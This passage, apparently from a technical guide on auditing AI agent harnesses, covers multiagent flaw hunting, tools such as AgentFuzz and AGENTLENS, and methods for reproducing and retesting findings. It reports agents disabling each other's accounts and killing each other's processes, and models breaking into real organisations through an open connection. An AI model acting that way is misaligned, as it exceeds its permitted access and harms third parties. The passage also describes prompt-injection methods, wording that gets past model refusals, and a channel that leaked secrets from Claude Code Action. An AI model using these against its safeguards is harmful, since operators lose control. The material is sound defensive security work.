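In all three systems, agents work on separate tasks and pass their results along a fixed route. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether agents would do better if they could organise the work themselves. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and to review one another's findings. The agents could talk on a shared forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid.

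The comparison was with Anthropic's standard method, in which separate agents each search an assigned part of the code and don't communicate. Both methods used Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Coordinated group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they could search | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

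The group found more than 12 times as many flaws as the separate agents, but this ratio overstates how much coordination helped. The group also used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. About half of its flaws were outside the core directories, where the separate agents had not been told to look. The roughly 133 flaws inside those directories took about 200,000 tokens each, even when all of the group's tokens are counted, compared with 310,000 for the separate agents. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The remaining difference is weak evidence that coordination helped, because each method was run only once and the separate agents found only 21 flaws.

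The freedom to search anywhere may still be valuable. The owner of the code wants to know about a serious flaw wherever it is, and the group found new ones at a roughly constant rate throughout its long run. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But separate agents without a forum could also be allowed to search outside the core directories. To isolate the effect of coordination, an experimenter would give both sides the same directories, the same number of tokens and the same freedom to choose, and give only one side a forum.

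Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic concludes that the methods largely complement each other. The coordinated group found more than half of the separate agents' 21 flaws, but a reviewer who ran only the group would have missed the other nine. How much a reviewer can infer from such an overlap about undiscovered flaws depends on how independent the two searches were.

The coordinated group found 41 flaws when the researchers ran it with Claude Opus 4.8, so results with one model may not carry over to another. An AI arbiter made the final decisions, so the counts are not directly comparable with those from Mandiant or GitHub, where people tested or inspected the findings.

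### How agents fail together

Adding validators reduces errors much less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three validators wrongly accepts one in five false candidates. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three accept the same false candidate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If they all err for the same reason, it remains 20 percent. Even if only half of each validator's errors come from a shared cause, it is about 10 percent. Three matching verdicts from copies of one model are therefore weak evidence, because the copies may share the same errors.

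Anthropic's other experiments suggest that copies of a model behave alike. In one, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game chose the same name for their code branch. In another, the researchers asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and models. But an audit that gives 45 copies of one model the same prompt is close to the experimental conditions.

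Discussion can make things worse when only one agent knows the decisive fact. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority in about 85 percent of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts got nearly every case right, so most of the failures came from how the group shared and weighed information. Some agents never mentioned their private facts, and others didn't insist on them once the group seemed to agree.

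The same thing could happen with the mail agent. All four auditors might know that the policy engine checks file paths and that the agent has a sandbox, but only the one who read the file tool's code and settings knows that the sandbox doesn't cover file reading. If that auditor doesn't insist on the point, the group may agree that the tool is safe.

Agents can also be too trusting. In another test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have spotted the liar from contradictions, but nobody had told it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models in a route-choosing task fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. In an audit, a false report might be an agent's claim that it has checked a file and found nothing.

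These two failures call for opposite remedies. Making agents more sceptical of each other may lead them to dismiss the one agent that has the decisive fact, while making them more trusting will let a false all-clear spread. So telling them to be more careful in general won't solve both problems.

### Rules for dividing the work

The first pass should be blind, with each agent writing down the flaws it suspects before it sees any other agent's list. If an agent posts on a forum that a module looks safe, agents that read the post may skip that module. Blind passes take more work because several agents will read the same code and report the same flaw, but the duplicates are easy to merge afterwards. Blind passes also preserve a record of which agent found what on its own.

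The agents should differ in ways that affect what they notice. One can trace forward from incoming email while another traces backward from every line that opens a file. At least one can run on a model from a different company. GitHub recommends repeating its audit with a second model, since even a second run with the same model sometimes gives entirely different results. Changing only an agent's name or job title is unlikely to help as much, because the model and the code it reads stay the same.

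The validator tries to disprove each candidate finding before the agents discuss it. It receives the finding and the code, but not the other agents' opinions, and has to look for a specific reason why the attack would fail. Cloudflare found that setting two agents against each other in this way worked much better than telling one agent to be careful. The validator checks conclusions that the code is safe in the same way, and auditors can also test these conclusions as they would test a scanner, by planting a flaw and seeing whether the agents find it.

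When agents disagree, the reviewer weighs their evidence instead of counting votes. An agent that calls the mail agent's file tool unsafe has to name the attacker, the boundary and the line that opens the file, while an agent that calls it safe has to name the line that would stop the attack. If three agents say "safe" but none can name such a line, the reviewer should side with a single agent that has traced an attack path, at least until someone tests that path in the running system.

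Each agent that runs code also needs its own copy of the system under test. Anthropic once gave three agents contradictory instructions for rewriting the same program on a shared machine. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that killed each other's processes. Auditing agents have compatible goals, but one could still change a file or setting that another's test depends on.

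### When the audited code contains instructions

An auditing agent can itself be attacked through the code it reads, because comments, documentation, test data and file names can all contain prompt injection. SecurityBrief reports on attackers who target the AI tools that developers use to write or review code, and Google Cloud warns that giving privileged AI agents access to code and build systems creates new risks.

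In the simplest such attack, the attacker tries to hide a flaw. They could add a comment saying that a security team has approved a function, or write documentation that describes dangerous behaviour as intended. False documentation is harder to handle because an auditor needs to know what the software is for. GitHub's taskflows tell the model to read a component's README file when judging its purpose, and to reject reports of behaviour that the component is meant to have. A false README could therefore lead the audit to dismiss a real flaw. The Mandiant consultant who checks the threat model could notice the problem by comparing the model with how people really use the software.

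A more ambitious attack would use the auditing agent's tools. Cloudflare's hunters compile and run code, and its second system can search internal documents and settings for live services. By the labels used for the mail agent's tools, these agents combine untrusted text, critical operations and private data. Cloudflare runs exploit tests in a sandbox. But if the harness itself runs inside Docker, a common way of isolating programs, the operator must switch off two of Docker's protections before that sandbox will start. This matters more when a company audits a stranger's code than when it audits its own.

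Planted instructions can also spread through a shared forum. An agent that has followed one can repeat it to all the others in its own words, and they may trust that post more than a comment in the code. The operator can limit the damage by giving hunters read-only copies of the code, no real credentials and no internet access, and by keeping agents that can see private data away from raw source text. The mechanical checks also help, because a program that only confirms whether line 15 exists doesn't follow instructions in the code.

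## Reproducing a finding in the running agent and retesting the fix

The write-up of the mail agent's file flaw left one row open because nobody had shown that an email can get the model to request a file outside the work folder. Someone has to send such an email to a running copy of the agent and watch what happens, because the answer depends on how the model responds. More code reading won't settle this, whether one person or 45 agents do it.

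### The procedure

A reproduction has eight steps:

1. Build a copy of the agent that holds no real data and can't reach other people's systems.
2. Fix and record the versions of the harness, its libraries, the model and the settings.
3. Leave the default protections on.
4. Write down what will count as success before the first run.
5. Use a harmless marker in place of real damage.
6. Log every step from the incoming text to the effect.
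7. Run a control, which is the same test with the hostile part removed.
8. Give the written report to a second person, who repeats the test without help.

The mail agent's copy gets a new mailbox with invented messages and a token that works nowhere else. The copy has to reach the company that runs the model, but a small local web server can stand in for the rest of the internet. The reviewer then tries to open other outside connections from inside the copy, and all of them should fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

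Pinning the model is harder than pinning the code, because a provider may update a hosted model without changing its name. The reviewer requests a dated model version if one exists and records the date of each run either way.

Because the protections stay on during the test, the tester answers the harness's approval requests as a real owner plausibly would and logs each answer, since approving everything would effectively turn off the approval step.

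For the mail agent, the success condition could be that the owner asks only for a summary of her inbox, but the model receives the contents of a file outside the work folder. Writing this down first stops the reviewer from counting a near miss as a success, such as a reply that mentions only the file's name. Lv and colleagues likewise set a condition for each type of flaw before they began auditing.

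The reviewer tested the policy engine with a harmless marker, a file containing a unique word. This kind of test is less reliable when a model is involved, because the model may go along with a harmless request and refuse a harmful one. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) triggered 34 flaws with harmless markers and then tried to exploit each one for real. All 34 were exploitable, but 14 needed extra wording to get past the model's refusals or its standing instructions, and five needed a way around a sandbox. The mail agent's reviewer can bring the test closer to a real attack by making the marker file look like something worth protecting, such as a list of fake passwords.

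Good logs make a failed run informative:

| Where the run stopped | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The email never entered the prompt | The set-up is broken and the run tested nothing |
| The model read the email but didn't request the file | The model ignored the instruction this time |
| The model requested the file and the engine refused | A protection worked, or the copy differs from the code the reviewer read |
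| The engine allowed the request but the tool returned an error | The marker file may be missing or unreadable in this copy |

In the control run, the reviewer sends the same email without the hostile sentence. If the marker word still appears, something else caused it, perhaps the owner's request or a note that an earlier run left in the agent's memory. Starting each run from a clean copy rules out the leftover note.

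A second person tries to reproduce the finding using only the report. Any question they have to ask points to a gap in it. If their attempt fails, they and the original tester compare versions, settings and the number of runs before calling the finding false. A successful reproduction is weaker evidence than an independent discovery, because the second person knew what to look for and may have repeated a mistake in the instructions. For example, if the report tells the tester to ask the agent for the marker file, both people will see the file appear without having shown that a stranger could obtain it.

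### How many runs are enough

A model can respond differently each time it reads the same email. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails in all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, a reviewer who tries the attack ten times has an 11 percent chance of seeing it fail every time, and might then wrongly drop the candidate finding. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

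| Success rate per run | Chance that ten runs all fail | Runs needed to get the chance of total failure below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate when every run fails. If all 30 runs fail, solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives p = 0.095, so a success rate of nearly 10 percent is still compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Three divided by the number of runs approximates this bound.

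Even a rate that low is a risk, because the stranger can send more than one email. If each email has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 60 works is 95 percent.

These figures also apply only to the email that the reviewer tried. A different wording might work far more often, and an attacker will look for one. The 30 runs may also not be independent. If the reviewer has set the model's temperature to zero, the model may give almost the same answer every time, and 30 runs then reveal little more than one would. Varying the wording and the other messages in the inbox helps with both problems.

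The uncertainty is all in the model. The faulty check at line 15 of `policy.py` makes the same decision whenever it receives the same path, and a script can send it that path directly. So the reviewer reports the two results separately, here with invented numbers:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A script requests a file outside the work folder | Marker returned in 5 of 5 runs |
| The owner asks for a summary and the inbox contains the hostile email | Marker returned in 6 of 20 runs |
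| The same, without the hostile sentence | Marker returned in 0 of 20 runs |

Six successes in 20 runs is 30 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 12 to 54 percent. So the counts are more useful to a maintainer than a phrase like "works about a third of the time".

If the email had never worked, the first row would still be true. The maintainer would have a confirmed defect to fix, but the finding would not count as verified, because no outside input had reached the defective code. With a different model, outside input could reach that code even if the harness stayed the same.

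### AgentFuzz: working back from a dangerous operation

Writing a test by hand for every candidate finding takes a long time in a large harness. *Fuzzing* automates part of the work by running a program on many varied inputs and watching for a particular failure. Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, which applies fuzzing to agents.

AgentFuzz starts from a list of dangerous operations, such as running text as code or querying a database, and uses CodeQL to find the functions that lead to each one. A model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that ought to make the agent use them. If the chain runs through a function called "calculator", the request might ask for a sum. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions ran, and scores the attempt:

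score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × D − P

S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the chain leading to the target. D is one divided by the remaining distance to the target in the code. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or chain, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

AgentFuzz next changes the request with the highest score. It can reword the request so that the agent chooses a different tool, or work out which value would satisfy a condition in the code and put that value in the request. Once a request reaches the dangerous operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless marker and checks whether the marker arrives there.

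The test covered 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces, all running on GPT-4o. Their code calls a dangerous operation in 828 places, and AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each. It found the 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and model fees were at most $6.90 per agent. Manual checks confirmed every flaw. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that relies on static analysis, reported 342 possible flaws in the same agents, ten of which were real.

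Liu and colleagues put AgentFuzz's recall at 97 percent, but they measured it against 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found. More informatively, they also read the code at a random sample of 83 places where AgentFuzz had found nothing, and one contained a real flaw. If each of the 34 flaws occupied a different one of the 828 places, AgentFuzz found nothing in the other 794, and one miss in 83 suggests about ten misses overall, which would put recall nearer 77 percent. But a single miss is very little evidence, and the sample is also compatible with around 50 missed flaws, or a recall of about 40 percent.

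The missed flaw needed two interactions, because the agent stored text from the first and that text reached the dangerous operation only in the second. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. Its attackers also talk to the agent directly, whereas the stranger in the mail example never does.

### AGENTLENS: testing whole attack paths

AGENTLENS, the system that Lv and colleagues built, tries to cover attacks that take several steps. It works in three stages.

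First, AGENTLENS builds a graph of the agent from its code and configuration. The nodes are components such as tools, memory functions and the interface to the model, and the edges show which component calls or passes data to which. It then marks suspected weaknesses on the nodes. Some come from public reports of flaws in similar components, and others from Claude Code, which scans the source with ten sets of instructions based on the OWASP Top 10 for agents. AGENTLENS also adds the agent's protections to the graph, including input checks and approval steps.

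Next, it looks for paths from an entry point to a critical operation. It drops any path that is wholly contained in another, and where several share the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps one. The remaining paths get a priority:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity is the sum of the scores for the weaknesses on the path, and length is the number of components. AGENTLENS divides each by the highest value among the remaining paths, so both run from 0 to 1. A path with the highest severity and the greatest length would score 0.4 and be tested before one with half the severity and a quarter of the length, which would score 0.275. The formula matters only when there isn't time to test every path, and in the experiments Lv and colleagues tested every remaining path.

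A model then writes a test input for each path, taking the recorded protections into account.

In the last stage, a model builds a realistic task of up to five turns around each input. Some operations need several turns because they depend on earlier work, such as running a test script that the agent must first write. The input can also arrive through a file, a retrieved document or a tool's output. AGENTLENS runs the scenario against the agent with its usual protections on and checks whether the prohibited effect occurred. Security experts then review the result.

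For the mail agent, a path would run from incoming email through the read mail tool and the model to the read file tool, and the check at line 15 would be recorded as a protection. The scenario might begin with an ordinary question about a meeting, then ask for the inbox summary in the second turn.

Lv and colleagues ran AGENTLENS with Claude Opus 4.6 on five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Lines of code | Components marked as weak | Paths tested | Flaws triggered |
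|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 |

An audit took 40 minutes on average. The audits found 44 flaws across 70 paths, or 63 percent, but this rate measures neither precision nor recall. Some of the paths where no flaw was found may be safe, while others may have failed by chance, as in the reviewer's ten runs.

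Roo-Code has ten times as much code as Aider but about half as many components in the weak components column. It may be better written, or the scan may have covered a smaller share of it, as Cloudflare found when a single session had to search a large repository. The number of triggered flaws doesn't show which explanation is right, because AGENTLENS tests only the paths that its graph contains.

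The system gave fairly steady results when repeated. It triggered seven flaws in four of five runs on Aider and eight in the other. With a different model, GLM-5.2, it triggered seven. But all five runs used the same graph, so only the test inputs and scenarios varied. A second team would have to build its own graph, and might mark different weaknesses and test different paths. Runs with equal counts may also have triggered different flaws.

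Lv and colleagues also removed parts of AGENTLENS one at a time and tested each reduced version on Aider, where it triggered fewer flaws than the full system. For example, AGENTLENS wrote inputs that Aider's character filter blocked when it lacked the record of protections, and some operations never became available without multi-turn scenarios.

### The comparison with AgentFuzz and the OpenClaw test

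The comparison that included Agent Audit also covered AgentFuzz, which triggered three flaws in Langflow and none in Aider. AGENTLENS found 11 in Langflow and eight in Aider. The headline claim that AGENTLENS detects 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities as AgentFuzz comes from the Langflow result alone (11 divided by three).

The Aider result shows that a dangerous path found in the code can be hard to turn into a working test. AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls leading to 44 dangerous operations. After excluding chains that were outside Aider's normal use or gave an attacker nothing to exploit, Lv and colleagues had 30 starting messages, none of which reached its target. Each message was for a different chain, so the result is weak evidence about any one chain. The tests failed mostly because AgentFuzz was built for single prompts and agents with a web interface, while Aider runs in a terminal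 and does much of its work over several turns.

Comparing tools by the number of flaws they find favours the one with the broader definition of a flaw. AgentFuzz counts only cases where a marker reaches a dangerous operation. AGENTLENS also counts cases where an attacker's coding standard leads the agent to write insecure code, which AgentFuzz wasn't designed to detect.

The test on OpenClaw is more useful because it checked AGENTLENS against known flaws. Lv and colleagues collected public CVE records for one version of OpenClaw, kept those with clear consequences that they could reproduce on Linux, and merged records with the same cause, which left 20 flaws. AGENTLENS found 15 of them, a recall of 75 percent, and raised no false alarms. With only 20 flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is wide, at roughly 51 to 91 percent. Flaws that someone has already found, published and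 reproduced are also likely to be easier to find than undiscovered ones.

The records were public, so they may have been in Claude Opus 4.6's training data. To check for this, Lv and colleagues gave the model the same task three times without the rest of the system, and it found zero, two and two of the 20 flaws. AGENTLENS's results are therefore unlikely to come from memorization alone. Memorization could still have helped, because a graph that points to the right component might prompt the model to recall a flaw it wouldn't have named unaided.

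### Who asked for the address in the Aider case?

Lv and colleagues describe in detail one of the 44 flaws they report, the missing address check in Aider (CVE-2026-10177). In the test, the attacker's README presents an internal address as the source of some documentation. The address belongs to a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives programs on a cloud machine information about that machine, sometimes including credentials.

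The scenario has four turns. The tester, playing the user, first asks Aider to read the README. In the second turn, the tester asks Aider to write a function that uses the address and to fetch the address to check the connection. Aider's web-fetching code prompts for confirmation and then makes the request. In the last two turns, the tester has Aider write a test script and run it.

This shows that Aider, in its normal workflow, requests an internal address without checking where it leads. But although the attacker's README supplied the address, the user told Aider to visit it and confirmed the fetch, and the user was the only person entitled to give Aider instructions. On a developer's own computer, the user could have made the same request with a web browser.

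This could still count as a vulnerability. A user who confirms an address may not recognise it as internal, and Aider doesn't point this out. If Aider runs on an employer's cloud machine, the credentials there may belong to the employer and be off limits to the user. A program that fetches addresses found in other people's files should arguably refuse internal ones by default. Each of these arguments depends on how Aider is deployed or on a rule that somebody has set, so the run alone can't settle whether this is a vulnerability. The run also demonstrated only a request to the address, which is a smaller effect than stolen credentials.

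Two control runs would help separate the README's effect from that of the user's request. In the first, the user asks only for the function, with the README unchanged. If Aider still offers to fetch the address, the attacker's text caused the offer. In the second, the address is removed from the README, but the user still asks Aider to fetch it. If Aider does so, the README made no difference.

The public record shows why a second person should work from the written report. NVD's *CVE-2026-10177 Detail* places the flaw in a file named `api_docs.py`. Lv and colleagues report that Aider wrote that file during the test at the tester's request, and that the missing check is in Aider's own web-fetching code. Someone following the record would therefore search Aider's source for a file that the test had produced. OSV's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software,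 repeats the file name and gives a low severity score of 2.1. It lists VulDB, a vulnerability database, as having assigned the CVE number. A proposed fix was still waiting for acceptance in August 2026.

The other published flaws start in different ways. Of the 12 with CVE identifiers, eight start with material from an attacker, such as a planted module, a poisoned comment or a hostile MCP server. One of the eight, in which a patch can change files outside Roo-Code's workspace, closely resembles the mail agent's flaw. Two others start with a request from the user, and one involves no injected text. The 44 are therefore best read as behaviours that really occurred, but someone still has to name the boundary at issue in each.

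Lv and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their automatic checks can misjudge a run when the visible evidence is incomplete, so people reviewed the results. Nearly all the agents they tested write code, so the findings may not carry over to agents with other tools. Nobody has a complete list of flaws for the five agents, so the number AGENTLENS missed is unknown.

### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the mail agent's maintainer reads the report and changes the policy engine to refuse any path that contains a step up to a parent folder. The reviewer repeats the original test and the marker no longer comes back, but that result alone is not enough to close the report.

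The reviewer should first run the test again on the old version. If the attack now fails there too, the provider may have changed the model, and the clean result on the new version doesn't show that the fix works. If the email still worked 30 percent of the time, the chance of nine failures in a row would be below 5 percent. But the true rate could have been as low as 12 percent, and then it would take 24 failures in a row to reach the same threshold. The scripted request avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the model. It also exposes a fix that only adds a warning to the prompt, since the script will still get the file.

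Then the reviewer tests variants, which are other inputs that the same cause would let through. The cause in the report was that the engine compares the written path with the folder's name and never resolves it. Steps up to a parent folder are only one way to exploit that:

| Requested path | Correct answer | Original code | Maintainer's first fix | Fix that resolves the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
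| An ordinary file in the work folder | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Steps up but stays inside the work folder | Allow | Allow | **Refuse** | Allow |
| Steps up and out of the work folder | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse | Refuse |
| A link in the work folder that points elsewhere | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | Refuse |
| A neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | Refuse |

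The first fix blocks the reported attack but misses two others and breaks a legitimate use. Breaking legitimate uses matters because owners tend to switch off protections that get in their way.

Variants can also turn up in other tools, and a reviewer who retests only the file tool will miss them. According to the inventory, the policy engine checks the first address that the web tool requests but not any address the site then redirects it to. A public page could therefore redirect the agent to a machine on the owner's home network. This is the same mistake in different code, because the engine approves what the model wrote and the tool then uses something else.

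How a report states the cause affects what the maintainer fixes. If this report had given the cause as "accepts paths with parent steps", the maintainer's first fix would have fully addressed the report. A good statement of the cause names the failed assumption, so a maintainer can look for other places that rely on it.

### Novee's repeated reports

Over several rounds of testing, Elad Meged of Novee reported a series of findings against the default configuration of Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically in a code repository. Each time, Anthropic patched the hole and paid a bounty. Meged told Help Net Security that each patch showed him where the line between safe and unsafe had moved, and so where to look next. In the last round, he could still recover secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. It needed no connection to an attacker's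 server and left no changed files or log entries.

Each patch closed the reported hole, and Meged says Anthropic runs dozens of checks in that workflow. But he objects that the patches left the underlying pattern in place. Later stages still rely on an early judgement that a command is safe, without rechecking it. Blocking one such command leaves others available.

As a structural fix, he proposes checking again at the point of use. The stage that publishes the output would check whether the text may be published, regardless of the result of an earlier stage's check on the command. This is the same remedy as opening the resolved file in the mail agent or checking a permission just before a message goes out.

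This is Meged's account, and a maintainer could describe the same history differently. Several flaws in a complicated workflow may be separate mistakes that look alike, and then fixing them one by one is reasonable. Fixing the underlying design also takes longer, and users need the known flaw fixed in the meantime. A reviewer can check whether a proposed fix would have prevented the earlier findings as well as the latest one. If it wouldn't have, the common cause is probably still there, and the reviewer can close the latest finding while keeping the cause listed as an open issue.

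Meged also thinks paying a bounty for each bypass sends the wrong signal, because it treats every report as an isolated bug. He prefers Google's decision to call its response an update to the trust model, which at least names the underlying problem. A reviewer with no say over bounties can get some of the same benefit by linking related reports and asking the maintainer to respond to their shared cause.

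He advises teams that run such agents to trace every path on which a later stage, with different rights, uses the agent's output or anything else the agent can change. In the mail agent, the morning job would be a good place to start, because it turns text from strangers' emails into a message that goes out without the owner's approval.

### Keeping the test

Once a fix holds, the scripted test becomes a *regression test*, which the maintainers run on every new version to check that the flaw hasn't returned. For the mail agent, these tests cover all five rows of the table and the redirect case. They take seconds and need no model, so there is little reason to skip them. Before adding the tests, the maintainers confirm that they fail on the old code, since a test that passes there can't detect the flaw.

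The hostile email is worth keeping too, but it costs money to run and gives a rate instead of a pass or fail, so it makes more sense to repeat it when the owner switches models or connects a new tool. With the path check fixed, the marker should never come back. The log will still show how often the model asks for the file. If a new model raises that from one request in 20 runs to 15 in 20, the system depends much more on the policy engine to block those requests.

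## What it shows when separate investigations find the same flaw

Suppose the owner of the mail agent hires a second firm to audit it, which also reports that the agent can read files outside the work folder. How much the second report adds depends on what that firm knew when it started, what the two audits had in common, and whether both reports describe the same flaw.

### Repeating a test, rechecking a report and searching blind

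The second firm might have rerun the first reviewer's script. If the marker word comes back, the first result wasn't specific to one machine. But the script contains every assumption its author made. If it starts the agent with settings the owner doesn't use, it will succeed for both firms without showing whether her own agent has the flaw.

The firm might instead have worked from the written report. Its check could then expose a wrong setting or a misread line, but the firm might never question the report's threat model.

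In a blind search, the firm gets the software without the report. If it still finds the flaw at line 15 of `policy.py`, it did so without being told where to look. Comparing the results of blind searches can also give some idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered, which repeating a known test cannot do.

### What the two audits had in common

Few pairs of audits are fully independent, so the reviewer records what they shared:

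| Shared by both audits | How it could make them agree on a mistake about the mail agent |
|---|---|
| People | A reviewer who believes the sandbox covers the file tool will believe it in both audits |
| Model | Two copies of a model may both accept line 15 as a sound check |
| Prompt | The same instructions may define a flaw too broadly, so both audits report behaviour the owner allows |
| Tools | The same scanner rule flags line 9 of `tools.py` without looking at the policy engine |
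| Inventory | Neither audit considers saved attachments, because the list of entry points leaves them out |
| Prior advisories | Both have read about a similar flaw in another agent and assume that this one has it too |

When a model finds a flaw, it is hard to rule out earlier advisories as its source, because the model's training data may include them. Flaws published after the model's training ended are safer test material.

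People pick up hints from each other too. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often more than one party reported the same flaw in four widely used programs. It points out that anyone who had followed two well-known researchers for a few months would have known that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look for flaws. Someone who then found one there would have done their own work, but the discovery would not be strictly independent. The paper leaves this problem unresolved.

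They count a flaw as rediscovered when Google's automated testing system and an outsider both find it, even if the two used similar tools. This suits their purpose of estimating how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw. An auditor who wants to know whether a flaw is real also has to consider what kind of tool found it. A fuzzer reports a crash in a running program, so two people using the same fuzzer have both at least seen the program fail, but two people relying on the same scanner rule may have seen only the same false alarm.

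A list of what the audits shared is more useful than a single independence score, because sharing something can weaken some conclusions more than others. For example, using the same inventory does little to weaken a finding that both audits confirmed in the running system, but it badly weakens their agreement that nothing else is wrong.

### Do two reports describe one flaw?

Suppose the first report on the mail agent says that the policy engine never resolves a path, so a request can step up and out of the work folder. The second firm might have reported any of the following:

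| Second report | Same symptom? | Same cause? | Same fix? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the work folder opens a file elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | One flaw |
| `read_file` opens whatever path it receives | Yes | Yes, described from the other end | Yes | One flaw |
| A settings error lets the command tool's sandbox read another folder | Yes, a private file enters the prompt | No | No | Two flaws |
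| The web tool follows a redirect to a machine on the home network | No | A similar mistake in different code | No | Two flaws with a common pattern |

Matching findings by symptom is quick, but it would merge the sandbox error with the path flaw, and the maintainer might then fix only one of them. Matching by line number would split the flaw in the second row into two, because one report cites `policy.py` and the other cites `tools.py`. The root cause is the best basis for a match, but readers can miss a shared cause when two reports describe it in very different words.

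To determine whether two reports describe the same flaw, a reviewer can apply the first report's fix to a scratch copy and run the second report's test, then do the same the other way round. If each fix stops both attacks, the reports describe one flaw. If only one fix stops both, it may address a broader cause that includes the flaw in the other report.

The result depends on a proper fix. The maintainer's first attempt, which rejected any path that steps up a directory, would have stopped the first attack but not the one through a link, so one flaw would have looked like two. Removing the file tool would stop every attack that uses it, including any unrelated to paths. The reviewer therefore uses the smallest change that fully restores the broken rule.

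Herr and colleagues had to revise their results because some of their matches were wrong. They had first relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug tracker, but some of these marked repeated reports from one person or from Google's automated system. Manual checks and newly accessible records reduced the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. For example, the tracker listed two duplicates of a flaw in how Chrome reads a text file, but one concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the other.

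Records can also fail to show that separate investigations found the same flaw. Two parties discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's vulnerability page credits only one of them.

### How much agreement raises the odds

A hypothetical audit shows how much a second review adds. The audit produces 1,000 candidate findings, of which 30 percent are real. One reviewer flags 60 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the false ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates then examines the same 1,000 candidates.

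| Candidates | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Flagged by the first reviewer | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Flagged by both, with independent errors | 108 | 28 | 79% |
| Flagged by both, when the second copies the first half the time | 144 | 84 | 63% |
| Flagged by both, when the second always copies the first | 180 | 140 | 56% |

The second reviewer is independent here if it flags 60 percent of real candidates and 20 percent of false ones, whatever the first reviewer decided. It then rejects 112 of the 140 false candidates that the first let through, which raises the share of flagged candidates that are real from 56 to 79 percent. A second reviewer that always makes the same decisions as the first rejects none of the 140, so the share stays at 56 percent.

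Investigations can repeat each other's mistakes without deliberate copying. In GitHub's audit, a model missed a second login check, and another copy of that model with the same files and prompt could easily miss it too.

Disagreement is informative too, if the second reviewer really examined the candidate. Of the 320 candidates that the first reviewer flagged, an independent second reviewer would not flag 184, and 72 of those (39 percent) would be real flaws. That is lower than the 56 percent for all 320 but higher than the 30 percent for the whole list.

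Investigators in a blind search do not work from a shared list, so the second may never look where the first found a possible flaw. Suppose a candidate flagged by the first reviewer has a 56 percent chance of being real. Suppose also that the second search finds only 15 percent of real flaws and has a 1 percent chance of reporting any particular false candidate from the first. If the second search does not report the candidate, the chance that it is real drops only to 52 percent. If it does report it, the chance rises to 95 percent, because two searches would rarely produce the same false finding by accident.

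The 95 percent figure assumes that the second search repeats only 1 percent of the first's false alarms. If the searches share a misunderstanding and that rate is 15 percent, the chance that a flaw they both report is real falls to 56 percent. An auditor rarely knows these rates, so it makes more sense to reduce what the searches share than to calculate a precise probability from their agreement.

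### Estimating how many flaws both searches missed

The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. The method, called *capture–recapture*, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, then set the traps again. If most of the second catch is already marked, the population is probably small. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspections to 1992.

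Suppose one audit finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second audit found 10 of the first audit's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws in the code, its 15 finds imply a total of 30. In general:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

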